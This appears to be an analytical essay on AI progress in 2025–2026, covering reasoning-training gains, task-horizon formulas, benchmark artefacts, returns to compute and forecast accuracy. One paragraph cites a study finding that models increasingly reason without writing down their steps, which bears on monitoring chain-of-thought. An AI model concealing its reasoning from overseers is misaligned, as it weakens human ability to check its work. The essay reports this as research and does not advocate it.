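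| Maximum effort with tools | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| Predicted for both, if independent | 47.4% | 44.9% |

The combined scores are within a point of the prediction for both models. Longer reasoning and tools therefore seem to correct largely separate errors on this test. The tool runs also allowed a longer context, up to 512,000 tokens, which may account for some of the gain credited to tools.

On BrowseComp, however, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, raising reasoning effort from high to maximum added 20 points for V4-Flash but only 3 for V4-Pro, which was already at 80%. Extra reasoning also added little to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 when the model used its adapted harness. Gains that look independent at middling scores can overlap completely near the top of a benchmark.

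### When a model makes its successor's data

The third stage of R1's training is one round of a cycle in which a model solves problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the correct ones train a better model, which can then solve harder problems. Alibaba used several Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of pre-training text for Qwen3. Models can also help develop better models by improving software. According to Kimi (2026), the announcement of Kimi K3, an early version of K3 did most of the team's GPU code optimisation late in the project.

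Undetected errors could stop the cycle, and they get more common as the problems get harder. If a model is right with probability p, and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction f of its wrong answers, the share of wrong answers in the new training data is

(1 − p) · f / (p + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. When the model is right 60% of the time, only 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. When the model is right 5% of the time, 49% are wrong. A checker good enough for one generation of models can therefore fail on the harder problems needed for the next.

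The second threat is loss of variety. Each round keeps only the solutions that worked, which adds to the narrowing that RL can cause. A rare method needed for the next set of problems may therefore disappear. Old data and human text help, as they do against model collapse. DeepSeek also filtered automatically generated and templated pages out of V4's web data for this reason.

The cycle is safest when something outside the model checks the answers, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. For work that is hard to check, DeepSeek had V4 judge answers against rubrics and also trained its judging with RL, using a little human annotation. DeepSeek found the scores robust. But a model that fails to detect a certain kind of mistake in its own writing may also miss it when judging, and each turn of the cycle would reinforce the mistake. Developers could catch this by having people grade a random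 sample of accepted answers in every generation.

### Dividing the credit

Even with complete results, the credit each method gets for a combined gain can depend on how a developer measures it. In the first row of the opening table, two methods fix the same 20 errors. Whichever method the developer adds first appears to be worth 20 points, and the other nothing. If the developer instead removes one method at a time from the finished model, both appear to be worth nothing. Khatri and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect when they removed components from their finished RL recipe and the ceiling barely changed.

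A model can also gain from another model's training. Before DeepSeek released R1, it had partly distilled DeepSeek-V3 from an earlier reasoning model in the R1 series. In a test on V3's predecessor, this kind of distillation raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, but people usually compare R1 with the finished V3, which already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. That comparison understates how much reasoning training helped.

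Laboratories seldom publish the experiments that would separate these effects. DeepSeek's smaller V4 base model beats the previous generation's base model on many tests while using about a third as many parameters per token, and DeepSeek credits the network design, data and training together. *Kimi K3* (2026) likewise attributes a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to a new design and better training and data recipes, without separating their contributions. The next version, K3.1 Pro, doesn't allow a clean comparison either, because Moonshot replaced 24 of the 93 attention layers, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

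Outsiders can only guess from the pattern of scores which methods a developer used. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation from other companies' models. That is possible, but spending less on RL in those two fields would produce the same pattern.

A full test of the four methods would need 16 versions of one model, one for each combination of methods, including none. If each version took 4,000 GPU-hours, as each of Khatri and colleagues' test runs did, the test would use 64,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of their study's total. The results would hold only for a small model, but they would show which methods have gains that overlap.

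## Why can a small change have a large effect?

Raising a model's accuracy on each step of a task from 99% to 99.5% can double the length of task it finishes, because a long task has many steps at which the model can fail. Reinforcement learning (RL) on a single mathematics problem once doubled a model's score on a 500-problem test. A small change in training can have a large effect because it removes a fault that affects every update, or because it brings out an ability the model already had. Sometimes, though, most of a large gain comes from how researchers measured it.

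### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. To find the horizon length H, the number of steps it can complete with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
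|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 10 |

When mistakes are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy p from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, and the change looks small only because accuracy is already near its maximum.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is half the size of the first, but each gain doubles the model's horizon, from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277.

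Reducing step errors may still take a lot of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute cut step errors by only a fifth, the horizon would grow by about 25% each time. The gain from more compute therefore depends on how quickly errors fall, which developers can learn only from experiments.

### Adding up a long list

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a task when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

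Without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. Larger models lasted for many more turns, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Its average accuracy over the 15 turns must have been about 95.5% or lower, so its accuracy fell after the first step.

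To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a run of mistakes with another mistake. The largest models stayed near perfect for 100 turns when the history was free of errors, but even their accuracy fell when it was full of them.

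Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not lose accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Starting each turn without their earlier reasoning in view may have helped too, since removing the history also helped models that didn't reason.

The researchers then gave thinking models the whole list at once and looked for the longest list each could add with at least 80% success. The last column below uses the horizon formula to work out the accuracy per step that each result would imply:

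| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list five times as long as the next best model did, which implies that it was 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step. A test of single additions would need tens of thousands of questions to detect that difference.

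A code interpreter would add any of these lists instantly, so the result matters mainly for work that a model can't hand to a program. The type of step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models in the same size range could maintain a simple written counter where the running total failed, because each step of the counter only added 1.

### When errors aren't constant or independent

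Thinking doesn't always keep step accuracy constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, chains of simple arithmetic on numbers from two lists. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

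Most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. When Zhao kept the long lists but asked for only 24 values, the model did little better than when asked for all 48. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy dropped 31.5 percentage points between chains of 48 and 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that. Accuracy on short tasks can therefore overstate how far a model will get on long ones.

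In other work, the formula is too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office-style jobs that involve calling web services. The models completed 93% of single subtasks. If failures were independent, they would have completed 41% of chains of 20 subtasks, but they completed 74%. The 74% excludes groups of chains containing any that no model ever completed. Including those groups lowers it to 61%, still well above the prediction.

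Part of the gap arises because the marking covered only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. The rest is probably because failures cluster in certain workflows. For example, a hypothetical agent might get every step right in nine out of ten 20-step workflows and fail half the steps in the tenth. Its average step accuracy would be 95%, which would give it a 36% chance of completing a workflow if failures were independent. Its actual success rate would be about 90%, because it would complete the nine easy workflows and almost never the tenth.

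Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If a model with step accuracy p repairs a fraction c of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − c). A model with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine errors in ten can go about 690 steps instead of 69. Better error-checking could therefore increase the length of tasks a model can complete as much as a tenfold cut in errors would.

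*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model of clean, contaminated and failed runs to conclude that survival depends mainly on how often an agent detects and repairs its errors. The evidence it gathers suggests that agents often fail to do so. In repeated runs of the same tool-use tasks, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was.

### The half-life of an agent

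Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

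The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life, or 50% horizon, of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts a ratio of about three. Agents failed more short tasks than they would have at a constant failure rate.

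Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis that replaces the half-life formula with

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k greatly affects the length of task an agent can complete reliably. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long as this newer formula does, so Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain.

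Zhao showed in November that we can't conclude from these curves that any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 95% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 72.5% on one-hour tasks and 44% on four-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, success on four-hour tasks would be 0.725⁴, or 28%. The curve flattens even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

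Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate, and the rate seemed to rise for several strong models. However, this interpretation depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was false in Zhao's own arithmetic experiments. The half-life is a fair rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but not a safe basis for promising 99% reliability.

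### A rounding error in training

A small change to the training software can also have a large effect. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling of an RL run from 52% to 61% by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer.

RL systems usually have one program that writes answers quickly and another that updates the parameters. For each token, the update uses the ratio

ρ = (probability in the updating program) / (probability in the writing program)

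The ratio corrects for changes to the model since it generated the answer. If the parameters haven't changed, the ratio should be exactly 1, but it can differ because the two programs round their calculations differently.

The last layer gives each possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the available values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If one program rounds a score up and the other rounds it down, the ratio of the token's two probabilities can be e^0.125, or about 1.13, instead of 1. The rounding error then affects the update in the same way as a real change in the model. A 32-bit format makes the gaps about 65,000 times smaller.

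The fix takes little code, but it affects every token in every update, so the errors add up. The nine-point gain is well outside the margin of about two points that Khatri and colleagues found when they repeated a run, but it may overlap with the gains from other changes to the recipe.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. With the best problem they found, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

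Another problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The model could already do most of it and usually got only the last step wrong, the cube root of 2,048. It learned to give the expected answer within 100 training steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps after that. By training step 1,860, its reasoning on the sail problem had become a jumble of languages and code fragments around a correct calculation, but its answers to test problems were still readable.

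One problem can't teach a model algebra, geometry and probability, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Although the experiment used very little data, the model made 1.9 million attempts (1,860 steps with 1,024 answers each). s1 and LIMO similarly needed only about 1,000 examples to get a well-prepared model to reason at length. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

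Much of the gain came from answer format, as in the study of a small Qwen model described earlier. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for putting an answer in the right marker, whether or not it was correct, its score reached 65.4%. In the matching run with the sail problem and a reward for correct answers, it reached 72.8%. Rewarding format alone therefore produced a gain of 29.4 points, 80% of the 36.8 points gained by rewarding correct answers.

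In another test, the "correct" answer to the sail problem was set to 929,725, which the model practically never wrote and so was never rewarded for. The model still scored 64.4%, mainly because training included a separate term that encourages varied output. That term alone raised the score to 63.4% within 20 steps.

The method helped much less when a model had fewer untapped abilities or fewer faults to correct. Training on one problem raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 40.8% to 45.8%. A version of the Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions improved from 73.4% to 74.6%.

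### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave out rewards at random during training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops raising a token's probability once ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, passes a limit, often 1.2. A token with a 10% chance can rise only to 12% before the limit applies, but a token with a 90% chance never reaches the limit, because even 100% is a ratio of only 1.11. Random rewards otherwise push tokens up and down about equally, so this small bias toward already likely tokens can gradually strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

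One of those habits was useful for this Qwen model, which often solved mathematics problems by writing out Python code, even with no interpreter to run it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose with it. Models without a good habit to strengthen would gain nothing from the same bias.

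Other researchers suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a test without such problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The benefit of random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

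The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the test prompt didn't suit the base model, so some of the later improvement was probably the model adapting to the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because some researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too weak to produce any learning and report gains in other model families. These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them involves the model learning new mathematics from random rewards.

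### All-or-nothing scoring

A test can make steady progress look sudden if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily, but someone who sees only the second column would think the ability appeared suddenly at around 80%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported "emergent abilities" of large models were of this kind. When they scored the same outputs with measures that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

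The same formula, p^t, makes horizon length so sensitive to step accuracy. Whether the jump matters depends on the task. If a payment fails unless all ten digits of an account number are right, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% per digit raises the success rate from about 11% to about 90%. If a person will correct the output anyway, the number of wrong digits is a better measure, and it falls smoothly as accuracy improves.

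### Telling a real gain from an artefact

A low starting score can make a gain look large, but this is the easiest problem to rule out. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat the improvement from putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. In the one-problem experiments, adding the solved sail problem to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 36.0% to 59.0%. Measured from 59.0%, the gain from RL is about 14 points instead of 37.

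Researchers can also repeat the training with a reward that carries no information about correctness. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones (29.1 − 21.4). For the smaller model trained on the sail problem, they added 7.4 points more than a reward for format (72.8 − 65.4). These differences are better estimates of what the models learned from being told which answers were right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately uses random rewards to measure how much performance training can bring out of a model without that feedback.

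The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and the result should hold in more than one model family. Sinha and colleagues' lists of numbers meet both conditions, because a program can keep generating new lists and larger models had the advantage in both Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Khatri and colleagues tested the precision fix on problems held out of training, and there is a clear reason why it should work, but testing it on other model families would show how much of the nine-point gain carries over.

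For long tasks, researchers need scores for the parts as well as the whole. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make four independent repairs and completes all four 10% of the time. A 56% success rate on each repair would produce that result, even if the agent had no special weakness at long tasks. If a new version completes all four 41% of the time, an 80% success rate on each repair would fully explain the improvement. If single repairs have not improved that much, the new version has become better at something that only long tasks require, such as keeping track of its work or recovering from mistakes.

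## Have returns shrunk or grown since 2025?

In March 2025, the best public models completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they completed half of the tasks that take 27 hours, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress has been fast, but developers have also been spending more. Returns are the gains from a given amount of extra compute, money or research, and they can fall even while models improve quickly.

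### The record since 2025

The first three rows below come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from METR's update:

| Period | Time for METR's time horizon to double | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
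| METR's November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The two end points come from different sets of tasks, though. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January and added harder ones in November.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

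However, equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the growth before 2025 easier, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

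The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of that month. That lead is about four months of progress at the usual rate, and the score put Fable 5.2 above the trend. Small differences on the index need some caution, because Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 instead of 169.

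The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about four times and can double only once more before it nears the 100% limit, so its growth has to slow even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

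### Output per unit of input

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Suppose that rate continued for three years, along with a tenfold annual rise in the time horizon and 14 index points a year:

| Year | Training compute | Time horizon | Hours gained per unit of compute added | Index points gained per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
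| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | | |
| 1 | 4 | 10 hours | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 hours | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,000 hours | 18.8 | 0.3 |

The last two columns describe the same models and compute, but returns rise in one and fall sharply in the other only because the units differ. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, nobody can settle whether returns per unit of compute are falling in any absolute sense.

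Measured by time horizon, the returns to each doubling of training compute have grown since 2024. This assumes that compute quadrupled every year, which means it doubled twice a year. In 2024 the time horizon also doubled about twice, so each doubling of compute went with about one doubling of the horizon. At the pace of late 2026, each doubling of compute goes with about 1.7 doublings of the horizon.

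The true increase in returns to training compute could be larger, since some record-setting Claude models of 2026 came from fairly small training runs. But the calculation leaves out experiments, failed runs, researchers' time and the compute that models use to answer. If those inputs grew faster than training compute, returns on total spending may not have risen.

Outsiders know little about spending on research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion in July 2026. The money available has therefore grown enormously, but we can't tell from revenue how much went into research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. A slowdown would be a useful natural experiment,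 because progress could keep its pace only if returns were rising.

The time and money spent on each task are easier to observe, and both have been falling for some kinds of work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30% faster.

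The best models are still expensive, though. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 100,000-token answer costs $4, which is 16 times as much as with Composer 2.5. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think many tasks already aren't worth Fable 5.2's price. People with such tasks gain nothing from the newest model's higher benchmark scores until its price falls.

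### More research effort or better returns?

AI agents now add to a company's research labour by writing code and running experiments. Progress can therefore speed up even if the company hires nobody and each unit of effort achieves no more than before.

METR examined the pace of progress at Anthropic, with access to internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and compute. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

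The people who drew these conclusions saw the data, but outsiders can't check most of their reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for a broader acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

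Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains what a faster pace of progress would imply for returns on research effort. Suppose the pace has doubled and is proportional to effort. If AI has also doubled total effort, the return on each unit is unchanged. If AI has raised effort by only 30%, the return must have risen by a factor of 2 / 1.3, or about 1.5. People who doubt that AI helps researchers much therefore have more reason to believe that returns have improved.

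Davidson thinks both have happened. Some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, as with RL, but if AI labour explains most of it, returns have risen only a little. A twofold speed-up is also evidence against the view that more labour is useless without more compute for experiments. Davidson still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will start to slow progress later.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. On that account, the extra progress came from extra input, and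 returns hadn't changed.

Google may be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or the two companies may measure progress differently. Google's position may also be changing. The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, said using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

### Work that is hard to check

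Most of the evidence comes from software and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Epoch AI tested models on something closer to ordinary office work. It gave them tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round in October, both averaging 65%. In the second round in November, none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

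A count of fully acceptable work would have missed the whole improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, because all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial progress. Such scoring also makes other gains look sudden. But an employer who needs finished work can't use 82% of a report without paying someone to find and fix the rest. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

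METR's November update found a similar contrast. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

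In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between work that can be checked and open-ended work. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger criticism using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used models' index scores to estimate their METR-style horizons at 80% success, then compared these with the length of task that models complete at 80% success in the companies' own work. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

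The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index rather than a METR measurement. Employees may also give a model vaguely described or impossible work, which lowers its success rate. Naam's finding that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October is more relevant to returns. If that lasts, benchmark gains are producing less and less practical improvement.

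Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check but is catching up, though perhaps more slowly in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. The Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance work that people have to judge, supports him. Two rounds of Epoch AI's test, a few weeks apart, can't establish a trend. Repeating the same tasks every six months, with graders who don't know which model or person did the work, would show whether the gap is widening.

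### How much belongs to the four routes?

The clearest evidence that reasoning training contributed is the timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on each of four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the next six months.

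Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted all three measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The faster pace therefore began with the first reasoning models in 2024 and had continued into 2026, though several steadily accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well.

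On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, progress didn't speed up. Models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at this kind of work. If so, reasoning training improved some abilities more than others, depending on what developers trained for. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

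Developers adopted longer thinking and better training within a few months of each other, so the timing of the gains doesn't show how much each contributed. In Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models, described earlier, each accounted for about half the gain.

Published decompositions of algorithmic progress are of limited use for judging whether returns have shrunk or grown. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, compared network designs by the compute needed to reach a given loss. Tools and RL don't lower that loss, so this method doesn't measure their benefits. It could measure gains from distillation and better data, but frontier developers don't publish how much of either they use.

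Pre-training has also kept contributing to gains. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. A better pre-trained model may solve problems without the written steps an older model needed. It would then score higher for the same number of tokens, which an outsider could easily mistake for an improvement in reasoning training.

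Reasoning training and longer thinking therefore probably account for most of the speed-up that began in 2024, at least in mathematics and code. The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 is much harder to explain, because better pre-training and research done by AI may both have contributed.

### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, provides another case, a January forecast for METR's 50% horizon:

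| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR horizon at 50% success | Cotra | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

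Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast much too low by March, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November the forecast looked fairly accurate. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the March estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

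Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress midway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores too literally. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gained only two points may be about to gain ten.

Forecasters were also sometimes too optimistic. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that a large increase in RL might have brought an eight-hour horizon by then, but large increases had come without any very large jump. Progress was also slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, estimated actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

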